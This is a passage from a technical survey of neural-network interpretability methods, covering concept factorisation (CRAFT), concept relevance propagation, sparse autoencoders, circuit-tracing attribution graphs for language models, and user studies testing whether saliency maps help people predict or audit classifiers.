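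Groups fitted to attributions depend on the target, so a reader needs new ones for each class. Gradients and attributions can also be negative, so one would have to treat positive and negative parts separately or drop the non-negativity constraint. Olah and colleagues fitted activations and kept the constraint. In their experience, this made the groups more independent and meaningful, though less efficient at rebuilding the cube.

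They also tried to make the groups in adjacent layers build on each other by splitting each lower-layer activation among the upper layer's groups, in proportion to the size of its attribution to each. For example, an activation of 6 with attributions of 2 and −1 to two upper groups is split into 4 and 2. They weren't confident that this was the best method.

The groups describe only one photograph. A profile records which channels were active together in that picture, so the dog-and-lawn groups would be a poor fit for a photograph of a dog in a swimming pool. Factorising the second photograph gives new groups, and group 1 in one picture may not correspond to group 1 in the other.

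### Concepts shared across a class

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, look for groups that recur in many images of a class, which they call concepts. They proceed as follows:

1. Collect the images that the network assigns to the class, including those it gets wrong.
2. Cut random crops from them, enlarge each crop to the input size, and compute its activations at a late layer.
3. Average each channel over positions, which leaves one list of channel activations per crop.
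4. Factorise the table of crops by channels.

The rows of the table are now crops instead of positions, and the crops with the largest amounts of a concept show a reader what it looks like. For a new photograph, the method holds the channel profiles fixed and finds the amount of each concept that best rebuilds the photograph's activations.

In one example, a ResNet-50 classified a picture of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. An ordinary heatmap couldn't explain this mistake. CRAFT found two influential concepts, which Fel and colleagues interpreted from the image crops as dirt and the ski pants worn by people shovelling snow.

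A concept may still mix several things, because a network's late layers increasingly merge images of the same class. The method can split such a concept by taking the 10% of crops where it is strongest and factorising their activations at an earlier layer. Non-experts asked to pick the odd one out of five crops were right 61% of the time for the original concepts and 67% for the sub-concepts. Experts were right 70% and 75% of the time, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

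#### Ranking the concepts

To measure a concept's importance, the method multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and runs the rest of the network. With M_i as the multiplier of concept i and Y as the output, the total Sobol index is

S_i = E[Var(Y | all multipliers except M_i)] / Var(Y)

A concept's total Sobol index is the share of the output's variance that remains, on average, when all the other concepts are fixed. Unlike a gradient, it reflects large changes and interactions. For two redundant concepts with the score min(1, x₁ + x₂), gradients and single removals both give zero, but each concept has a total Sobol index of 0.60.

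However, the index doesn't distinguish well between kinds of interaction. For x₁ · x₂, where both concepts are necessary, each index is 0.57, almost the same as when either is enough. The index also ignores sign. The scores 5x₁ + x₂ and 5x₁ − x₂ both give indices of 0.96 and 0.04, so a reader can't tell evidence for the class from evidence against it.

Fel and colleagues tested the Sobol ranking of concepts on more than 100,000 images by removing concepts in order of importance. The class score fell faster with this ranking than with one based on TCAV's directional derivatives, and it rose faster when they added concepts back. The test uses activations rebuilt from the concepts, so it compares the concepts with each other but doesn't measure what the rebuilding left out.

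#### Mapping each concept

CRAFT draws a separate heatmap for each concept by using the amount of that concept as the target. This amount is the solution to an optimisation problem, so there is no simple formula to differentiate. But the solution must keep satisfying certain equations when the activations change slightly, and implicit differentiation uses this to calculate how fast the amount changes.

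For example, with a single concept and a profile of (3, 1), the best amount for activations a₁ and a₂ is (3a₁ + a₂)/10, so the rates are 0.3 and 0.1. Backpropagation then continues to the pixels or a hidden layer, and almost any attribution method can produce the heatmap. Fel and colleagues used Grad-CAM for some examples, and its averaging of gradients affects a concept's map in the same way as it affects a class map.

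A concept map shows where the network detected a concept, which isn't necessarily where the concept affected the class score. The concept's importance to the class is estimated separately, from many images of that class. A reader therefore learns that dirt matters for "shovel" and where the dirt is in this photograph, but not how much each patch of dirt contributed to this answer. Comparing "shovel" with another class is also awkward, because each profile comes from images assigned to one class.

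*CRAFT* reports an advantage over ordinary heatmaps in two of three tasks where people had to predict the network's answers. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a later account of methods for large vision models, presents the same approach of splitting concepts, ranking them with Sobol indices and mapping them. It also requires non-negative activations, which many layers of a vision transformer don't produce.

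### A heatmap for every channel

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, keep the network's own channels and draw a heatmap for each. They start from relevance propagation, whose basic rule divides a unit's relevance among the units below in proportion to their contributions, including negative ones.

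When the backward pass reaches a chosen hidden layer, one can set the relevance of every channel except one to zero and continue to the pixels. The resulting map shows the relevance that passed through that channel. An ordinary map for "dog" already sets the relevance of the other classes to zero at the output. Masking both the output and the hidden layer gives a map for "dog through fur", if the remaining channel responds to fur. One can also keep several channels in a layer, or mask more layers to follow a narrower path.

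The basic rule conserves relevance, so each map adds up to its channel's contribution, and the maps for all channels add up to the ordinary map. The channel totals show what the ordinary map hides. Suppose a fur channel contributes 6, spread evenly over 60 pixels, and an eye channel contributes 2, spread evenly over 4 pixels. In the ordinary map, each fur pixel has a value of 0.1 and each eye pixel 0.5, so the eye looks more important even though fur contributes three times as much. Achtibat and colleagues show this effect in a photograph of a dog, where the eye dominated the combined heatmap but the fur contributed more to the answer.

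#### Activity and effect

Four channels of a VGG-16 network show why activation maps aren't enough. All four responded to buttons, and their activation maps were partly similar on some photographs. For a photograph of a remote control, two channels for round buttons contributed to the right answer, while one for keyboard layouts counted against it. For a laptop, the signs of these contributions were almost reversed. The fourth channel mattered little for either class but a lot for "typewriter keyboard". A heatmap of activations, like the one in the 2018 display, would have made the four channels look largely interchangeable.

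The same reasoning applies to the example images that explain what a channel detects. People usually choose the images where the channel fires most strongly, but Achtibat and colleagues choose those where it is most relevant to the answer. In another VGG-16, the images with the strongest activations suggested that some channels respond to white strokes, but the most relevant images showed that the network used these channels mainly to detect writing. The network used a watermark in one photograph of a safe as evidence for the class.

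Achtibat and colleagues then switched off the 20 channels most relevant on the watermark, one after another, and found that the watermark had helped but wasn't decisive. One of the channels also picked up watermarks in photographs of whistles, mops and can openers. It had legitimate uses too, such as detecting a puma's whiskers or a spider's web, so deleting it would probably harm predictions for other classes.

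The maps have some of the problems of relevance propagation. Achtibat and colleagues followed the common practice of using different propagation rules in different parts of the network. If the layers below the masked channel use the positive-only rule, the maps of two channels may become more alike as relevance is propagated toward the input, just as the maps of two classes do. A channel that responds to both cats and cars still has only one map, although that map shows which of the two mattered.

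Readers also have more to look at. A late layer of VGG-16 has 512 channels, each with its own map and example images, so the display shows only the most relevant ones. Because relevance is conserved, the display could easily also show what share of the total the omitted channels contribute. The paper's concept atlas fits the result into one picture by labelling each region with the channel most relevant there, but this again hides every channel below the first or second.

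In a study, participants detected whether a classifier relied on a black border more accurately with these displays than with four types of ordinary heatmap.

### More features than channels

A network may represent more concepts than it has channels, in which case each concept is spread over many channels and each channel takes part in several concepts. A factorisation into a few groups can't separate them all. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of features, of which only a few are active at a time. In its simplest form, it computes

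f = max(0, W_e·a + b)  and  â = W_d·f

where a is the list of channel activations at one position, f the feature activations and â the rebuilt list. Training minimises ‖a − â‖² plus a penalty on active features. The dictionary comes from the whole dataset, so one feature can recur across images and classes, unlike a group made for one photograph or a concept made for one class.

In a vision model, the autoencoder can run at every position, which gives each feature a map. The attribution of a feature at a position is its activation times the dot product of its column in W_d with the gradient. If a dictionary for mixed4d had 8,000 features and 20 were active at each position, a photograph would have 3,920 active values instead of 103,488. That is still too many to read without ranking them.

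The ResNet-50 contribution study of 2026 trained its autoencoder on contributions summed over positions, so the autoencoder's modes show which channels contributed together but not where.

Dictionaries trained on language models have shown two further weaknesses. In *feature splitting*, the dictionary breaks one idea into several narrow features. In *feature absorption*, a narrow feature activates in place of a broader one, so a feature for American cities can fail to activate for New York and Los Angeles. A larger dictionary may therefore rebuild the activations more accurately but be harder to interpret.

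### Attribution graphs for language models

Sparse autoencoders describe what a layer represents but not how the network computes it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) examines this computation in language models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. A language model processes text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. A token's place in the row corresponds to a position in an image.

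At each layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and a block of neurons called an MLP then processes each token separately. Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to predict the MLPs' outputs from their inputs. Each of its features takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Substituting these features for the MLPs gives a replacement model whose units people can interpret more easily.

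For a particular prompt, the researchers then fix the attention patterns and a scaling step at their actual values, and add back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Between two features, only linear steps remain. The direct effect of feature s on feature t is

A_{s→t} = a_s · w_{s→t}

where a_s is the activation of s and w_{s→t} is the rate at which the input to t changes with it. This is activation times gradient once more, but here it gives the exact term in the sum, because no nonlinear step lies between the two features.

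The result is a graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the likely next tokens. For example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features that promote each word's first letter to a feature that promotes "DAG".

#### Several outputs and pruning

A graph can include several likely next tokens, so it isn't limited to one target. To decide what to keep, the researchers take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node to add up to 1. With these values in a matrix A, the influence through paths of every length is

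B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

If a logit gets 0.6 of its input from one feature, and that feature gets 0.5 of its own input from an error node, the error node's influence on the logit along this path is 0.3. When there are several output tokens, the method averages a node's influence on them, weighted by their probabilities.

This average does not show which nodes separate one class from another. If the dog's body and ears were two nodes leading to the logits for Labrador, beagle and cat, the body would have about 83% of the influence and the ears 17%, although only the ears separate the two breeds. The original edges keep their signs, so a reader could still find the difference if pruning did not remove the ears node.

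The default pruning keeps the nodes with about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges with about 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. Here are the results for one prompt, also an acronym, at four thresholds:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
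| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes in the graph rather than from errors, counting pruned nodes as errors. Graphs for longer or more complicated prompts often still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges after pruning. Researchers then group similar features by hand, which takes time and probably loses more information.

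#### How much the graphs recover

Adding the errors back guarantees that the model for a prompt gives exactly the same output as the original. A harder test is to run the replacement model without these corrections. Ameisen and colleagues did this for a small 18-layer model, using their largest transcoder, which has 10 million features. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. They had left out prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the figure might be higher on ordinary text.

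The transcoder for the 18-layer model had an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with 88 active features per token. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of 21.7%, with 235 active features. Errors can affect a whole explanation more than a single step. In one example, completeness before pruning was 0.80, but only 61% of the influence on the output led back to the prompt. The other 39% started at error nodes, which nobody can interpret. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was 0.78, and 37% of the influence led back to the prompt.

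Ameisen and colleagues also switched off features in the original model and compared the effects with the graph. Over 20 prompts, the rank correlation between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. This supports using the graphs to find hypotheses, but they were less accurate over longer distances. After a change to one layer, the states of the two models pointed in similar directions one layer later, with a cosine similarity of around 0.8, but diverged further in later layers.

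Fixing the attention patterns leaves out another part of the computation. When the model answers "B" to a multiple-choice question, the graph shows that it copied the letter next to the right answer, but not how it identified that answer. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, although an inactive feature can affect the output, as when the model answers a question because something suppressed its "can't answer" features. When the model refused a disguised request to write malware, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to those words.

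Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says the graphs "(partially)" reveal the model's steps. The released software, *circuit-tracer*, computes the graphs for other models and lets users test hypotheses by setting features to chosen values.

### What each display keeps

The table compares the displays for one target or prompt. The image figures are for a 224 by 224 pixel photograph and layer mixed4d, and the six groups are only an example.

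| Display | Class | Position | Channel | Items to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel map | One target per map | Every pixel | Added up | 1 map with 50,176 pixels |
| Hidden-layer spatial map | One target per map | 196 positions | Added up | 1 map with 196 cells |
| Channel attribution | One number per class for each channel | Added up | All 528 channels | 528 numbers and pictures, or the top few |
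| Groups fitted to activations | One number per class for each group | One map per group | One profile per group | 6 maps and 6 profiles |
| Attribution graph | Several likely next tokens | Each token in the prompt | Learned features replace channels | 55 nodes in the acronym example, often hundreds, plus edges |

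## What people learn from these displays

A display that keeps more of the activation cube shows readers more, but they won't necessarily understand the network any better. Researchers have tested explanations by asking people to predict a network's output, tell its correct outputs from its incorrect ones, notice a flaw planted in it, or rate how confident or convinced they feel.

For the first three, researchers know what counts as a good answer, so they can compare participants' answers with guessing or with those of a group that saw no explanation. A confidence rating has no such standard, because confidence helps when the network is right but does harm when it is wrong. A display that raises confidence in both cases could leave people worse off.

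### Predicting what the network will answer

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background whether a VGG16 network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Before each answer, participants studied 12 similar photographs along with the network's results. The network had found the animal in six of them, missed it in three, and reported an animal that wasn't there in three. Half of the participants also saw a relevance propagation map for each of the 12 examples, but not for the photograph they were asked about.

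Participants with maps predicted 60.7% of the network's answers correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one photograph in 14. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, so someone who always answered "yes" would have scored 71%. Participants didn't know that proportion, but neither group had learned enough about the network to match that score.

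Participants also overestimated the network, predicting a correct result in 67.3% of cases when it was correct in only 42.9%. Across all participants, predictions were accurate for 79.4% of correct detections, 46.9% of false alarms and 36.7% of misses. The paper's conclusion instead gives 49.2% for false alarms and 43.8% for misses. These figures probably describe the group that saw maps, because they come after that group's overall score in the text. If so, the group without maps must have scored about 45% on false alarms and 30% on misses, and almost all the benefit of the maps came from photographs the network got wrong. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their study design can't support conclusions about separate types of outcome.

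The maps had a much clearer effect on what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network used. Things a map can highlight, such as legs or an outline, made up 83.9% of the features named by people who saw maps and 54.6% of those named by people who didn't. People without maps mentioned background and colour more often. Alqaraawi and colleagues worry that maps may draw attention away from properties such as contrast and lighting, which can affect the network's answer but have no particular location. Participants reported about the same confidence in all groups.

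#### Two tasks where maps helped and one where they didn't

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger experiment, with 1,150 participants, in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. Each person saw five images with the network's answers, tried to predict its answers for seven new images, and repeated this twice with fresh examples. Maps accompanied only the examples, so participants had to learn a rule they could apply to the test images. One comparison group saw no maps. Another saw heatmaps of visually striking areas, computed without the network, to control for the possibility that any heatmap would make people pay more attention.

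The three tasks used different networks and pairs of classes:

- **Husky or wolf:** the network relied on the background, such as snow or grass.
- **Leaves:** the network distinguished two plant families that people can't tell apart by leaf shape.
- **Foxes:** an ImageNet network often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

These are the percentages of correct predictions, averaged over the three sessions:

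| Display | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Heatmap unrelated to the network | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| Gradient averaged over noisy copies (SmoothGrad) | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |
| Occlusion | 74.9 | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| Input times gradient | 65.7 | 79.6 | 56.7 |

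For huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no map. For leaves, the same was true of the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. No method helped with the foxes. Grad-CAM's large gain in the husky task, 21 percentage points, shows that an ordinary saliency map can teach people something useful about a network.

Colin and colleagues looked for reasons why the maps failed on the foxes, and found that maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. They infer that a map shows where to look but not what the network detected there. If it marks the ears of both foxes, the reader still doesn't know whether the network responded to their width or to their pointed tips. Neither the maps' visual complexity nor their scores on the deletion test, which removes the brightest pixels, explained the failure. If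 anything, methods that did better on that test were slightly less useful to people.

Olah and colleagues made the same complaint about adding up channels, and there is now some evidence for it from people, though it is indirect. The correlation covers six methods but only three tasks, which also differ in other ways. For example, the husky network's rule fits in one sentence, while whatever separated the foxes may not. Kit foxes and red foxes also share most of their visible features, so a missing contrast between the classes could explain the failure as well as missing channels could. Colin and colleagues did not test a display that shows either the contrast or the channels.

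### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A reader who sees one map for the winning class may simply find it convincing. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this in studies with 950 participants. The researchers hid the class names so that people would have to rely on the explanations. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its map and judged whether the prediction was correct.

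In a study by Kim and colleagues, participants who saw Grad-CAM maps of bird photographs accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions, but also 67.2% of the wrong ones. On ImageNet, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%. The maps therefore helped participants only a little in spotting errors. Kim and colleagues call this acceptance of wrong predictions confirmation bias. Their study had no comparison group without explanations, so we can't tell how much of the misplaced trust came from the maps. Alqaraawi's participants overestimated their network even when they saw no maps.

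In a second task, participants saw four maps of the same photograph, each for a different class, and had to pick the class that was correct. Most of them also picked the class they thought the network had predicted. Guessing would give 25% for either question. The table shows the percentage of right choices:

| Maps and photographs | Network's prediction | Correct class | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
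| Grad-CAM, birds | right | 71.2 | 69.2 |
| Grad-CAM, birds | wrong | 26.4 | 53.6 |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | right | 51.2 | 48.0 |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | wrong | 30.0 | 35.6 |
| BagNet, birds | right | 45.6 | 50.4 |
| BagNet, birds | wrong | 32.0 | 30.0 |

When the network was wrong about a bird, people could often tell from the Grad-CAM maps which class it had chosen, but they picked the correct class hardly more often than by guessing. This isn't necessarily a fault in the maps. If a network is wrong, its evidence favours the wrong class, so a participant who reads four accurate maps well will choose that class. The maps explain the network's preference, but judging whether that preference is sensible takes some knowledge of birds, which Kim and colleagues had deliberately made hard to use.

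The BagNet results bear more directly on shared evidence. This network scores small regions of the image separately for each class, adds up the scores and predicts the class with the highest total, so its heatmaps show exactly the scores it adds up. To find the predicted class, participants only had to choose the map with the strongest overall colour, yet they did so in only about half of the cases when the network was right and 30% when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues conclude that BagNet's maps for the leading classes look too similar for people to tell apart. Showing accurate single-class maps side by side is evidently not enough to make their differences visible.

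*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague concepts on a fine-grained scale, which makes the answers unreliable. The criticism mainly concerns methods that compare a photograph with stored example patches. It doesn't apply to the task of choosing among four maps, which requires no rating.

Ratings were a poor guide to performance in these studies. On a five-point scale, participants rated their understanding of the method at 3.8 after the task and at 3.5 after seeing their scores. Several wrote that they had done worse than expected, and none wrote that they had done better. Participants also said they would give up explanations only if the network were more accurate, by an average of 6.2% in low-risk uses and 10.9% in high-risk ones. Evidently people can value an explanation highly even when it doesn't help them detect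 an error.

### Finding a flaw nobody has described

Developers often use saliency maps to check whether a network relies on something irrelevant, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether this works when the developer doesn't know what to look for. They trained networks to associate one class with a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as flawed only if adding the cue made it assign more than 85% of images from other classes to the associated class.

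In a user study by Adebayo and colleagues, 200 participants rated how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half had trained a model before. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores for named concepts, the training images that had most influenced a prediction, or only the predictions. The researchers warned one group about possible irrelevant cues but not the other.

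No explanation helped unwarned participants detect the flaw. Among warned participants, only TCAV helped, and only when the cue was visible, which the background blur was not. TCAV had an advantage here because a person who suspects a tag can look up the score for "tag", whereas someone reading a saliency map has to notice the tag and realise that it matters.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the explanations from flawed and normal networks by computer. To simulate a developer who doesn't know about the cue, they used images that didn't contain it, and none of the methods reliably distinguished the flawed network from the normal one. A saliency map explains the network's output for one image, so a map of an image without the cue can't show how the network would respond to the cue. To confirm a suspected cue, the researchers advise using images that contain it and computing the map for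 the class associated with it. Because each map covers only one class, a developer can also miss a flaw by choosing the right image but the wrong class. Switching classes is easy, but a developer who doesn't already suspect the flaw won't know which class to choose.

One likely reason maps helped in the husky task is that every photograph had a background, so people had many chances to see that the network relied on it. They also had only two possible answers to choose from when making predictions. An irrelevant cue that appears in a few images of one class is much harder to find by browsing.

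*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues after all, and proposes a way to score different types of explanation method on this ability. Such a score can show that an explanation contains a trace of the flaw, but not whether a person would notice it. Adebayo and colleagues also found that saliency maps sometimes suggested that a network relied on a cue when it didn't.

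### Do contrastive maps help?

Xie and colleagues tested their two-stage maps, which contrast clusters of classes first and then the classes within each cluster. For each photograph, participants saw two heatmaps and the names of two classes that ResNet-50 tends to confuse, and had to match them. Selvaraju and colleagues had set a similar task for Grad-CAM, but with two different objects in the picture. The participants were 60 postgraduates on a machine learning course and 60 first-year undergraduates with no experience of training such networks. Each person worked with only one type of map, all of them built on RISE, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5:

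| | Separate maps | One stage, multiplying | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, postgraduates | 45% | 57% | 83% |
| Accuracy, undergraduates | 40% | 51% | 75% |
| Confidence, postgraduates | 1.6 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Confidence, undergraduates | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

Guessing gives 50%, so the two-stage maps made a big difference. In one example, the map for "ambulance" marked a red cross on the vehicle and the map for "police van" didn't, which makes it easy to match each map to its class. This is good evidence that contrast lets people tell apart the maps for two easily confused classes, where separate maps had failed.

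With separate maps, however, both groups were right less than half the time, and the reported confidence intervals exclude 50%. This is odd, because people shown two nearly identical maps should be right half the time. Small differences between the maps may have misled them, or the photographs may have been unusual. Xie and colleagues restricted the choice of images and class pairs to keep the study manageable. They also left out the one-stage map that subtracts, although it had done better than the multiplying one in their automatic tests. So the study can't show how much of the gain came from forming clusters and how much from subtracting.

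The matching task also differs from predicting what the network will do. Participants can match the maps by asking which part of the picture they would use themselves, which works when the map marks the red cross on an ambulance. If a network recognised ambulances by the road surface, an accurate contrastive map would mark the road, and people would probably find it hard to match with "ambulance". High accuracy on this task shows that people can match the marked differences to the right classes, which is only part of understanding the network.

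The undergraduates' confidence doubled from 1.4 with separate maps to 2.8 with one-stage maps, but their accuracy rose only from 40% to 51%, about what they would get by guessing. With the two-stage maps, confidence and accuracy were both high.

#### A study that measured confidence alone

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) produce contrastive maps by altering the photograph in *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map*. To explain why a bird is classified as a hummingbird and not a nightingale, their method makes small changes to the pixels that lower the hummingbird logit and raise the nightingale logit, while keeping the other logits nearly constant. It then computes a Grad-CAM-like map for both the original and the altered photograph, without setting negative values to zero. The difference between the two maps gives a positive heatmap of what favours the hummingbird and a negative one of what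 favours the nightingale.

In one study, 100 engineering students were shown maps for ten ImageNet photographs. They first guessed how the network might classify each picture, then saw its result and rated how far each of three types of map convinced them of that result. The average ratings out of 5 were 4.34 for the contrastive maps, 4.02 for Grad-CAM and 2.93 for I-GOS. At the end, 92% said the contrastive explanation had increased their confidence in the model.

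Wang and colleagues present this as evidence that their maps help users understand the model's predictions more deeply. But the study didn't test participants' understanding of the network after they saw the maps. The averages also combine photographs the network classified correctly with those it got wrong, so we can't tell whether the extra confidence was justified. In the HIVE studies, people found most of the wrong predictions convincing as well.

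The lead over Grad-CAM is also fairly small, at about a third of a point. Wang and colleagues compared the ratings using a test meant for separate groups of people, but each student rated all three types, so a test for paired ratings would have been better. Even with a paired test, the result would still be about how persuasive the maps are.

### Do concept displays help?

Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT, which breaks a network's activations for a class into recurring concepts, on the same three tasks as Colin and colleagues, a benchmark Fel helped design. This is a fairer test than asking whether people like the concepts, because participants had to predict the network's answers for new images. CRAFT did better than ordinary heatmaps on two of the three tasks. The odd-one-out experiments, where people sorted image crops, only tested whether the crops for a concept look alike to people, so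 someone could pass them perfectly without knowing how the network uses the concept.

A CRAFT display differs from a heatmap in several ways. The image crops alone might help someone predict the network's answers, because they serve as extra examples. *Sparks of Explainability* describes an additional condition in which participants saw only the concepts for the class, without a map of where each appeared in the photograph. Comparing the two conditions tests what the location maps add, but not what people gain from separating the channels, because both conditions include the concepts.

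The black-border experiment by Achtibat and colleagues has the same problem. Its displays combine channel heatmaps with example images, and either could account for the result. TCAV's success with forewarned participants doesn't settle the question either, because it depended on someone having named the right concept.

### Changing one thing at a time

None of these experiments isolates the effect of showing more than one class. Xie and colleagues showed every participant maps for two classes, so their study tested contrast, not the number of classes. Kim and colleagues used one map in one task and four in the other, but participants answered different questions in the two tasks. The closest evidence is a side result from Alqaraawi and colleagues, who showed half of their participants a bar chart of the network's ten highest class scores for each example. The chart didn't significantly improve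 their predictions (p = 0.169). With only 64 participants, the study could easily have missed a small benefit, and a bar chart doesn't show where in the image the evidence for each class lies.

None of these studies isolates the effect of adding channel information to a map. To do that, a study would need to show two groups the same locations and the same number of example images, but tell only one group which detectors were active at each location.

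Some recent work on contrastive maps includes no tests with people. Williamson and colleagues cite the HIVE studies as a reason to worry about maps that barely change with the class, but they evaluated CASE only with automatic tests.

A direct test could give four groups the same fox photographs. The first group would see a map for the predicted class, the second separate maps for both classes, the third a contrast between the two, and the fourth that contrast with the channels shown separately. Shitole and colleagues used a suitable task to compare their attention graphs with Grad-CAM and I-GOS. Participants had to predict the classifier's response when only a new selection of patches was visible. The answer depends on the network alone, so participants can't work it out just by knowing what a fox looks like, as they could when matching maps with labels.
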